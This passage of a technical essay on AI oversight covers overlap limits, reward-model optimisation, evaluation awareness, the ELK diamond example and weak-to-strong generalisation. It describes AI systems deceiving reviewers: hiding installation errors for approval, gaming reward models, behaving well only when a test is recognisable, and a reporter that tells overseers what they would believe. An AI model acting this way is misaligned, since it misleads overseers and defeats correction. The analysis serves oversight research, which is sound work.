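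Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets that leads gradually from one distribution to the other, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each estimator is trained on only its own two datasets but must then give ratios for inputs from elsewhere. Oversight faces the same problem on a larger scale. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch and found no harm from it in their experiments. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) reports further gains in accuracy on pairs of distant bell-shaped distributions, where the true ratio is known. Nobody knows the true ratio for two collections of safety arguments, so nobody can tell whether an estimator that works on bell curves also works on them.

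### Why rich descriptions rarely overlap

A more basic obstacle would remain even with perfect estimates. It comes from research on observational studies, in which investigators compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, without having assigned the treatment themselves. Suppose doctors decided who got a drug. To compare like with like, researchers match treated and untreated patients on *covariates* such as age and blood pressure. They then need two assumptions:

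- Among patients with the same covariates, who received the drug was as good as random.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the drug and some chance of not receiving it.

The second assumption, which statisticians call overlap, is that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If doctors treated everyone with a blood pressure above 160, overlap fails, because a treated patient at 170 has no untreated counterpart. *Strict overlap* requires both chances to be at least some fixed number η above zero. Recording more covariates makes the first assumption, that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, more plausible. But it also makes it easier to predict who got the drug, which can make overlap less plausible.

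Treated patients in an observational study correspond to the target in oversight, untreated patients to the source, and covariates to the features of a question. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) proved in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that strict overlap limits how far the two groups' average covariates can differ. As the number of covariates grows, the average difference per covariate must shrink towards zero unless the covariates are highly correlated.

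Oversight needs only half of strict overlap, since every target input needs source counterparts but not the reverse. For k uncorrelated features, each measured in units of its standard deviation in the source, their result then becomes

average difference in means ≤ √((1/C − 1) / k)

Rearranging this gives the largest C that a given difference allows. Suppose each feature's mean differs by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice in any one feature.

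| Number of features | Largest possible C | Best guarantee at 1% source error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | none |

An assessor who compares the regimes one feature at a time can therefore find them nearly identical even when they barely overlap. If the features are correlated, so that a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in 10,000 of them, the regimes can differ more and still overlap. That may well be true of text, but someone has to show it for the features in use.

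A single feature can also rule out strict overlap. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if a feature follows a bell curve in each group and the two curves differ at all, the ratio between them becomes extreme far from the centre. But few inputs lie that far out, so a bound that allows for a share r of uncovered inputs can still be useful.

Researchers often respond by *trimming*, which means dropping the patients without counterparts. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share they can keep is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by η. If a classifier can identify the group with 99% accuracy and η is 0.1, at most 10% of patients remain. Trimming also changes the question, because the study then describes only the patients who remain. An AI judge that used trimming would have to abstain on every question outside the overlap.

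Researchers can sometimes estimate an effect without overlap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes *regression discontinuity*, which applies when a cut-off decides who gets a treatment. To study the effect of legal access to alcohol, researchers can compare death rates just below and just above the legal drinking age. They have to assume that nothing else affecting mortality changes abruptly at that age, and they learn the effect only at that age. Similarly, trustworthy labels near the limit of human competence could support conclusions about questions slightly beyond it, but not far beyond it.

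### What a coarser description leaves out

A coarser description can restore overlap that a rich one destroys. But it can also discard the information that determines the correct answer, as random compression did for the part-of-speech tagger, so the assessor has to keep that information and drop the rest.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, met this problem when studying how the tone of an email affects the time until a reply. The full text reveals whether an email is polite, so no rude email has a polite counterpart with the same text. They trained a language model to keep information that predicts the outcome and discard what reveals only the tone. This is close to what an assessor would want, but their data include outcomes for both polite and rude emails. In oversight, the outcomes are the correct labels, and they exist only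 for the source. A model can learn from them which features matter in the source, but not which others begin to matter in the target.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) shows how badly this can fail. In its example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. A feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

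| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Inputs with label 1 | above −0.5 | below 1.5 |
| Inputs after the map | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Inputs with label 1 after the map | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Before the map, the regimes don't overlap, but a single rule that labels points between −0.5 and 1.5 as 1 and all others as 0 is right in both. After the map, the regimes match perfectly, so C is 1 and d is 0. But each point between 0 and 1 now has opposite labels in the two regimes, so any rule is wrong about it in exactly one of them. Source error and target error therefore always sum to 1, and a judge with no source error gets every target input wrong. Dividing that source error of 0 by C would give a target error bound of 0, but the bound depends on a shared labelling function, which the regimes no longer have after the map. λ has risen from 0 to 1.

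This could happen by accident. Suppose the inputs are the lengths of arguments on some scale, where very short arguments omit steps and very long ones contain mistakes. An assessor who compares each argument's length with the average for its regime applies a map of this kind. The longer arguments are right among those that can be checked, while the shorter ones are right among the rest.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that matching features across the two regimes must cause errors when the proportion of each label differs between them. Suppose an AI's answers are right 95% of the time on source questions and 60% of the time on target questions. If the features have the same distribution in both regimes, a judge that relies on them approves the same share of answers in both. A judge with a 1% error rate on source questions approves at least 94% of the answers there, and so at least 94% of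 the target answers. Only 60% of the target answers are right, so at least 34% are wrong but approved. An AI will often be less accurate on harder questions, and a representation that hides the difference between the regimes also hides this drop in accuracy.

A designer who drops a feature to restore overlap should therefore explain why the correct answer doesn't depend on that feature in the target regime. This is easy when the feature is a report's typeface. It is harder when the feature is the presence of an unfamiliar concept, though dropping that feature may be what restores the overlap.

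### How optimisation removes overlap

In oversight, overlap that exists when people collect labels can disappear later. Developers who use RLHF or similar methods often train a *reward model* on human comparisons and use its scores in place of human judgement. The source is then the answers that people compared, and the target is the answers the AI gives after being optimised for high scores.

The simplest optimisation is *best-of-N*, in which the AI writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so C is at least 1/N. Suppose 1% of the AI's answers are bad but the reward model rates them as good. In the worst case, it scores them above all other answers, so it picks a bad answer whenever one is among the N.

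| N | C is at least | Bound on the share of bad answers | Share if bad answers score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 500 | 0.002 | none | 99.3% |

The 1/C bound is ordinarily pessimistic, because nothing makes a judge's mistakes coincide with the inputs that become more common. Best-of-N, however, selects for those mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the loss from a reward model's errors can grow with the square root of N. On a set of mathematics problems, they found that accuracy first rose with N and then fell. They also devised a selection method that limits how much likelier any answer can become, which lets the designer fix the overlap in advance. Its guarantee does not deteriorate as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality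 of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal at producing answers that beat a reference answer, but they agree that a large N risks failure.

Reinforcement learning can move the answers much further. It commonly maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of e^10, about 22,000, over an answer with a reward of 0. Sriraman and Block think any uniform limit on such ratios is unlikely to hold for the long answers that models now write.

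*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a shift of this kind in training on legal reasoning. Over the second half of training, the reward the model was optimising averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. Answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the length limit. Citations and legal jargon, almost absent before training, became common in some answers. A plot of answer lengths would have revealed this loss of overlap, but other shifts are harder to see. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score answers highly if they contained apologies. The paper also found that a model's internal representation of a fixed question and answer changed markedly during training, so an overlap check based on internal features also goes out of date. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a visual reward model's failure was masked on the subset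 of cases that optimisation amplifies.

The assessor should therefore ask for an overlap check on the system's current outputs. Zhao's monograph recommends tracking during training, among other things, the divergence from the original model, accuracy on held-out comparisons and the examples with extreme rewards. Developers can also collect new labels for the new answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less. Retraining also works only while people can still judge the new answers.

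A deployed system can shift its own target population by changing how people behave. Liu, Chen and Wei (2021), in *Induced Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The lender's model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay down the debt. The usual error bound still holds, but its d and λ now refer to the population the model produces, which nobody can sample before the model is in use. Companies whose safety reports must pass an AI judge would have the same reason to adapt what they write.

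### Situations too dangerous to sample

Sometimes the only way to obtain a label is to risk an accident. There is a correct answer to whether an AI agent would misuse control of a power grid, but the direct way to learn it is to give the agent control and watch. Since nobody should do that, the source contains only agents without real control, and the target contains agents that have it. A safety policy decides which regime a case falls into, much like the doctors' rule about blood pressure. C is therefore 0 for any description that includes real control, and more labels from agents without it can't raise C.

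Developers instead use staged tests, in which the agent operates an imitation power grid. Such a test can restore overlap in the features the agent perceives, but only if the agent cannot tell the imitation from a real grid. The scores of 0.76 to 0.89 that Li and colleagues measured suggest that current models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear rule applied to a model's internal activations separates evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, whatever the model's size or architecture. Yet in more than 93.9% of samples, the models wrote nothing to suggest that they recognised a test, so the absence of such a remark is poor evidence that a model did not recognise one.

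Neither study shows that models act on the difference between tests and other situations, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that they measured an ability, not an inclination. The ability alone is enough to create the overlap problem, because an agent that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, and does as it likes otherwise, is consistent with every label that recognisable tests can produce.

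Small real accidents can provide some of the missing evidence. The deployment transcripts that Li and colleagues used include cases in which agents took unauthorised actions or deleted data. These cases show how agents behave with real access, and the harm is small enough to bear. An assessor who applies this evidence to a power grid must still assume that agents behave the same way when the stakes are higher.

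## Checking whether human labels still track the truth

The assumption of a shared labelling function concerns correct answers, but developers train on reviewers' verdicts. "Give the correct answer" and "give the answer people would approve" fit the trustworthy labels about equally well, so they can serve as g and g′. A system that learns the second rule has learned what its trainers taught it, and they will see nothing wrong in their data.

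### What a perfect imitator scores

Suppose reviewers judge 99% of source questions correctly but only 70% of target questions, approving a persuasive false answer on the other 30%. A team trains an AI judge on the reviewers' labels for the source questions. The table compares an imitator, which always gives the reviewers' verdict, with an honest judge, which always gives the correct one.

| | Imitator | Honest judge |
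|---|---|---|
| Agrees with reviewers on source questions | 100% | 99% |
| Is correct on source questions | 99% | 100% |
| Agrees with reviewers on target questions | 100% | 70% |
| Is correct on target questions | 70% | 100% |

The team can measure only agreement with the reviewers' labels. On the source questions, the imitator agrees with them one percentage point more often than the honest judge does, so training that rewards agreement favours the imitator. Over 10,000 labels, the honest judge is marked wrong 100 times because the reviewers made a mistake. If the team then spot-checks target questions with the same reviewers, the honest judge appears wrong 30% of the time.

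The imitator matches the labels better than the other judge only when reviewers share mistakes, such as overlooking one kind of bug. If reviewers make mistakes at random, both judges agree with the labels 99% of the time. An assessor can find out which case applies by having better-informed experts recheck a sample of source labels and seeing whether the errors cluster.

Questions that reviewers misjudge have a probability of 1% in the source and 30% in the target, so the weight ratio C is at most 1/30. If an overlap check gives a C of 0.5, its features must omit whatever makes the false answers persuasive.

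### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the best-known version of this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture.

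To predict what a hijacked camera will show, the predictor must in some form represent the hijacking. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in that training:

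- The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and puts them into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted footage and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If the training labels contain no errors, both reporters answer every training question correctly. They differ once the AI finds a theft that no viewer could detect, because the translator then reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

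Better labels narrow the gap between labels and the truth but don't close it, because a reporter that gives the best-informed person's conclusions would still match every label. One proposal is to have a trusted person tamper with the vault in ways that would fool other viewers, then label the result. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that gives the best conclusions a person could draw from the same evidence. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but turning everything the predictor has learned into science that people understand might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

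### Penalties and their counterexamples

Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty to add to the reporter's training error that would be larger for the simulator. They tested each idea by trying to describe a possible predictor for which it would fail.

The translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows, because it needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which is large but has a fixed size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a very long dictionary entry.

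The translator may need less computation time than the simulator, because it can look up results that the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question. But looking things up also takes a lot of computation in a large enough predictor, and the simulator needs only enough reasoning to match the training labels, which may take little. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample more hopeful than those before it. A dataset with hard enough inference problems might give the translator a lasting advantage, though nobody had constructed one.

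A reporter that uses the predicted footage is suspicious, because the footage is the last thing the predictor computes. This test fails if a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Before the predictor works out whether the theft happens, it can already work out that no viewer will notice anything. A dishonest reporter can stop as soon as the predictor has established that either the diamond is there or people will think so, which is earlier than an honest reporter can finish.

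A simulator works with any predictor that produces footage, but a translator fits only one, so training could penalise reporters that work with too many predictors. A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This check takes little computation if the predictor has a short description, as a vast simulation governed by a few physical laws would.

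People could test a reporter for inconsistency by comparing its answers about two nearly identical scenarios, one where the tampering is obvious and one where it is hidden. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case would fail this check. But another bad reporter might pass by working out which sets of answers satisfy every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would be easy enough, though they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

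These counterexamples show that training could produce the simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator, since the predictor already does most of the necessary computation. They rejected any method with a conceivable failure because they wanted one that would still work for systems far more capable than people. An assessor who accepts a lower standard can use the counterexamples as a list of conditions to ask about. For example, a developer who relies on a complexity penalty should have some evidence that the predictor's concepts are close to human ones.

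The analysis also mostly assumes perfect labels. With the reviewers in the earlier example, any penalty on the simulator would have to outweigh the translator's 100 apparent mistakes in every 10,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is clearly better, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They also note that a method needing only 10,000 labels to find the translator could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

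The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those it judged to overcome every counterexample already published. It then found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family rewards a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A simulator could pass this test by encoding information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

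Another proposal requires the reporter's answers to change gradually when the predictor's state changes gradually. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two camera frames, a simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while a translator keeps answering "stolen". But a predictor might represent the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would then change the predictor's state only slightly but reverse the sentence's meaning, so the translator's answer would also change abruptly.

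### Training on approval

So far we have treated the reviewers' 30% error rate as fixed, but training an AI on their approval can raise it, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found on programming tasks. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why we should expect this whenever reviewers see only part of what an AI does.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software and a reviewer reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, so if the log has no record of the installation, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −8 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. A success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a log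 with no record of the installation conceals a failure, the reviewer values that outcome at 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6. The strategies then compare as follows.

| Strategy | Average value as the reviewer sees it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 4.2 | 1 |
| Don't try | −1.6 | 0 |

Training on the reviewer's verdicts selects for hiding errors. With these numbers, the incentive disappears only if the reviewer thinks more than 62.5% of silent logs hide a failure.

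Lang and colleagues use *deceptive inflation* to describe an agent scoring better because reviewers overestimate it more. *Overjustification* is the opposite fault, in which the agent sacrifices real value so that reviewers underestimate it less, for instance by filling the log with details nobody wants. They proved that if what happens fully determines what the reviewer sees, a strategy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best strategy that looks worse.

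Giving reviewers more time and information may not correct their verdicts. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge answers from a version of GPT-4. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 participants talked with the model about questions chosen to be hard for non-specialists. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped them when the model was wrong, but did not help overall. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

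Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had scored higher with an AI assistant than they or the assistant did alone. On the specialised exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest.

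Deference makes labels useless for correcting the AI. If reviewers always defer to a model that is right 75% of the time, their verdicts are also right 75% of the time, but they approve all its mistakes. These studies used an old version of GPT-4, and people have even more reason to defer to today's more accurate models.

### Recovering the truth from flawed verdicts

If developers know how reviewers go wrong, they can sometimes correct for it. Lang and colleagues worked out exactly when this is possible for reviewers who see only part of what happened. Let G(s) be the true value of a complete course of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the reviewer assigns to s after observing o. The reviewer's preferences then depend on the average

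(B · G)(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) · G(s)

Suppose the developers know B, know how differences in these averages turn into choices, and have unlimited comparisons. The choices then determine G, up to a constant that makes no difference to which behaviour is best, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here ker B contains every change to the values that averages to zero after every observation and so never affects a verdict. The set im Γ contains the value functions that some assignment of rewards to individual states can produce. The condition therefore requires every nonzero change that a reward function can produce to affect at least one verdict.

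The installation example fails this condition. When the log shows a success, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent was ready to hide errors. Suppose the reviewer thinks both possibilities are equally likely. If a success is worth 10 with or without hiding, the average is 10. The average is also 10 if a success is worth 20 with hiding and 0 without it. The reviewer's comparisons would be the same in both cases, so a learner with a perfect model of the reviewer might still conclude that hiding errors is good.

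Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated reviewer in four small cases. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four, while a learner given the reviewer's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left the true values ambiguous. They also proved that, if the condition holds, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

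Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people notice features and add up how much they like each one, since real reviewers don't assign probabilities to complete courses of events. In one example, a reviewer scores programs for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table below shows the features the reviewer believes each program has. The scores are based on the assumption that the reviewer's true weights, which the developers don't know, are −5, −2, 1 and 3.

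| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Program D contains a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. From programs A to D, developers can work out that validity has a weight of 3, simplicity 1 and a syntax error −2. They can't work out the weight of a vulnerability, or even whether it is negative, because the reviewer has never noticed one. Program E's score of −2 implies that the weight is −5, so the true value of D is −5 + 3 = −2, not the 3 that the reviewer gave it.

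The general condition is that any change to the weights that preserves all the reviewer's scores must also preserve all the true values. If developers know nothing about the weights in advance, the true features of every possible behaviour must be a weighted sum of the features that the reviewer perceived in the examples. Reviewers can therefore make many mistakes, but they must have noticed each relevant kind of flaw in at least one example. If no reviewer has ever noticed a kind of flaw, its column in the table of perceived features contains only zeros, and more verdicts of the same sort can't change that.

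The correction also requires someone to know that D contains a vulnerability and that the reviewer missed it. Someone can know this in a constructed example, but on target questions nobody can list the true features of an answer. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need the reviewer's exact belief model. They can use a broader model if it meets the same condition and can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the exact one can. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI systems. Developers would then assume, instead of that reviewers are right, that an AI's representations contain the features people care about and that developers can read those representations correctly on target questions. Reading them correctly is much the same task as finding the direct translator.

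### Concepts that no longer apply

Even a perfect model of reviewers' mistakes requires each question to have a correct answer. Suppose a company has always used an AI's "successor" to mean the next model it trains from scratch, but now runs a fleet of agents that continually retrain one another and asks whether the successor will be safe. Two reasonable definitions of "successor" might give the same answer for every system built so far but different answers for the fleet, and no experiment could show that either is the right one. Until someone chooses a definition, the target error on such questions has no definite value.

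In other cases the question has an answer, but people lose the ability to express it. Christiano and colleagues consider letting labellers adopt whatever picture of the world gives the best predictions. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case labellers who used it would no longer know how to label the footage. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict their problem to questions with unambiguous answers, so even a complete solution would leave borderline cases unresolved.

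Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods for getting truthful answers from a model can identify questions without a definite answer. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method should give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect solutions a low one and value judgements something in between. None of the methods tested, which used either no labels or labels only from easier tasks, did this reliably. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But real cases may be harder than this test, because an undefined concept in a technical safety argument may look precise, while any reader can tell a political opinion from arithmetic.

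If a labelling form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", reviewers have to pick one even when a question has no definite answer. Assessors can ask for a third option, "no definite answer", and check whether reviewers choose it more often as the questions become less familiar. When two reviewers disagree, it also helps to have each write down what they took the key terms to mean. More training can correct reviewers' mistakes, but it can't settle which definition to use if nobody has chosen one.

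### When the labelling process drifts

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, describe a failure that they call *supervision drift*. It occurs when labels relate differently to the inputs in different contexts:

P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′)

where y is the label, x the input's features, and c and c′ are two contexts. In the language of this problem, the same features no longer predict the same verdict.

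Their example comes from experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that interferes with chosen RNA molecules in a cell. They had no direct measurement of the tool's effectiveness, so they used an indirect score for each RNA transcript, based on how the cells' response changed between the second and seventh day. Models had to predict this score from each transcript's measured abundance. The table gives the results for ridge regression, a simple linear method. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the transcripts in exactly the right order, and 0 means they are no help in ordering them.

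| Trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cell line HEK293FT, day 2 | Held-out transcripts, same cells and day | 0.442 |
| Cell line K562, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 2 | 0.399 |
| HEK293FT, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 7 | 0.008 |

The models generalized to a different kind of cell but not to a time point five days later. More flexible methods did little better, with rank correlations of 0.056 and 0.139 on day 7. All of them predicted the size of the scores less accurately than always guessing the average would have. A team that had tested only across cell lines would have had good reason to trust the models, but would have been wrong to trust them on day 7.

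The study is only a partial parallel to human review, because Shoeibi and colleagues kept the same label for each transcript throughout, and the measurements' relationship to that label changed. The label is a difference between day 7 and day 2, so a high reading on day 2 tends to lower it and a high reading on day 7 tends to raise it. This may explain some of the collapse, although they report the same overall pattern with labels recomputed from external data.

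Their diagnostic applies to human review better than their numbers do. They compared which features were associated with the label in each context, and found similar associations in the two cell lines but very different ones on the two days. A team can make the same comparison with reviewers' verdicts, because people can give verdicts on target questions even when those verdicts are unreliable. The team might find, for example, that an argument's length barely predicts approval on source questions but strongly predicts it on target questions. This would suggest that reviewers have begun to judge by appearance, perhaps because they can no longer follow the content.

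The comparison is worth repeating whenever the reviewers, their guidelines or their AI tools change, and after each round of training on their verdicts. It can reveal a change in how people judge, but finding no change doesn't prove that their judgments are accurate. For example, reviewers who trust any argument that cites well-known results will show the same pattern on source and target questions, even if such arguments are usually right on the source questions and usually wrong on the target ones.

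## What schemes that rely on generalisation assume

Some schemes train a system where labels are good or easy to get, sometimes with no labels at all, and rely on it to answer hard questions correctly. They don't improve human judgement of those questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one version that accepts a flawed training signal and changes something else, such as the architecture, the training objective or the optimiser, so that the system generalises well anyway. These schemes still need an assumption that excludes g′, the rule that fits the labels but gives wrong answers in the target regime.

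### Easy-to-hard generalisation

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses problems where a supervisor can reliably label an easy subset of questions but not the hard ones.

1. Reviewers answer a pool of questions, and the developers keep only the answers they trust.
2. The developers train a system on those questions and answers.
3. They use it on hard questions without further labels.

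In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) give the example of a reward model that learns to judge grocery lists for healthy meals and then has to judge attempts at major advances in AI safety research.

| Element | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Source | Questions that reviewers answer reliably |
| Target | Harder questions |
| Overlap | None, because the developers leave the hard questions out on purpose |
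| Labels | Correct on the easy questions |
| Extra structure | One rule is right on both easy and hard questions, and training finds it |

The last row contains two assumptions. The first is that λ is small. The second is that training produces the rule that is right on both kinds of question, rather than another rule that fits the easy ones equally well.

Lang and Forré model easy-to-hard generalisation by showing people only cases they judge correctly. If value is a weighted sum of features, as in their model, this can work without overlap between easy and hard cases. For example, if easy programs show that validity is worth 3 and each syntax error −2, then a valid program with forty syntax errors is worth 3 − 80 = −77, even if no easy program had more than three. Keeping only easy questions makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes every example of a flaw that occurs only in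 hard questions, so the labels don't determine that flaw's weight.

Someone also has to decide which answers to trust. Radhakrishnan suggests training a reward model only on comparisons where the human rater felt confident. This works if confident raters are usually right, but participants in experiments by Recchia and colleagues became more confident even in wrong answers.

Radhakrishnan would rather rely on generalisation from one subject to another than from easy questions to hard ones. Developers would train a system on demanding work that people can evaluate, such as designing cryptographic protocols, and rely on it to do equally well in AI safety research. This assumes that the same rule is right in both subjects. Radhakrishnan expects this kind of generalisation to be easier, but only between fields about as close as two branches of computer science. Generalising from cryptography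 to population ethics might well be harder than generalising from easy to hard questions.

The training task can also differ in kind from the real one. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. This depends on three claims:

- Doing well at prediction indicates doing well at design.
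- That link survives the move from training to deployment.
- The agent's performance survives the move too.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about deployment, because developers can keep training the agent on the new data. The link between the two tasks is harder to establish. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, even an agent that predicts their results perfectly has learned to predict something other than honesty, and nobody can measure the link unless they can grade the real task.

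Some people hope that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will be enough. They point out that models already write well, although good writing has no clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so models had a good training signal for it.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Here the system does train on hard questions, but with unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues study this using a small AI model in place of the human reviewers and a large one in place of a superhuman system.

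1. Train the small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
2. Let it label new questions, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. For comparison, train the large model on correct labels. This gives the *strong ceiling performance*.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later studies have adopted the same steps. Burns and colleagues summarise the result as the *performance gap recovered*:

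PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If accuracy is 60% for the small model, 75% for the student and 85% for the ceiling, the PGR is 15/25 = 0.6. A student that copies every mistake the small model makes has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than the small model has a negative PGR. A high PGR doesn't imply high accuracy, since even a PGR of 1 leaves 15% of answers wrong in this example. Computing the PGR requires correct labels, so nobody can compute it for questions beyond human competence.

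| Element | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Source | Questions that the supervisor labels correctly, although nobody knows which these are |
| Target | Questions that it labels wrongly or not at all |
| Overlap | Mislabelled and unlabelled questions resemble correctly labelled ones |
| Labels | Mostly correct for each kind of answer |
| Extra structure | The student treats similar questions alike and can represent the truth, but can't easily fit the supervisor's mistakes |

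The standard set-up also assumes that the teacher's training questions, the student's training questions and the test questions all come from the same distribution, as Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. But human reviewers may have to label unfamiliar material, like a radiologist who is used to one machine's scans and has to read another's. In such conditions, Jeon and colleagues found that the student sometimes did worse than its teacher.

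### How a student can correct its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only weighs individual words can fit these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words, in which case it learns nothing about other reviews. A student that starts from a representation of whole sentences may more easily learn what positive reviews have in common.

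To explain the difference, they give each question a *neighbourhood*, such as the set of all its fluent paraphrases. Among questions with the same correct answer, such as all the flawed arguments, α is the fraction that the teacher mislabels. The theory needs two conditions.

- *Expansion* means that large sets of questions have many neighbours in another set. For sets A and B, every part U of B that makes up more than a share q of B must have neighbours that satisfy P(neighbours of U | A) > c · P(U | B).
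- *Neighbourhood robustness* means that the student gives a question and its neighbours the same answer.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of flawed arguments as sound, and expansion holds with c = 0.9 from the correctly labelled arguments to the mislabelled ones.

1. Let the student be right about all the correctly labelled arguments.
2. By expansion, these have neighbours among more than 90% of the mislabelled ones.
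3. A robust student gives those neighbours the same answer, "flawed", which is correct.
4. It is therefore wrong about fewer than 10% of the mislabelled arguments, or 2% of all flawed arguments.

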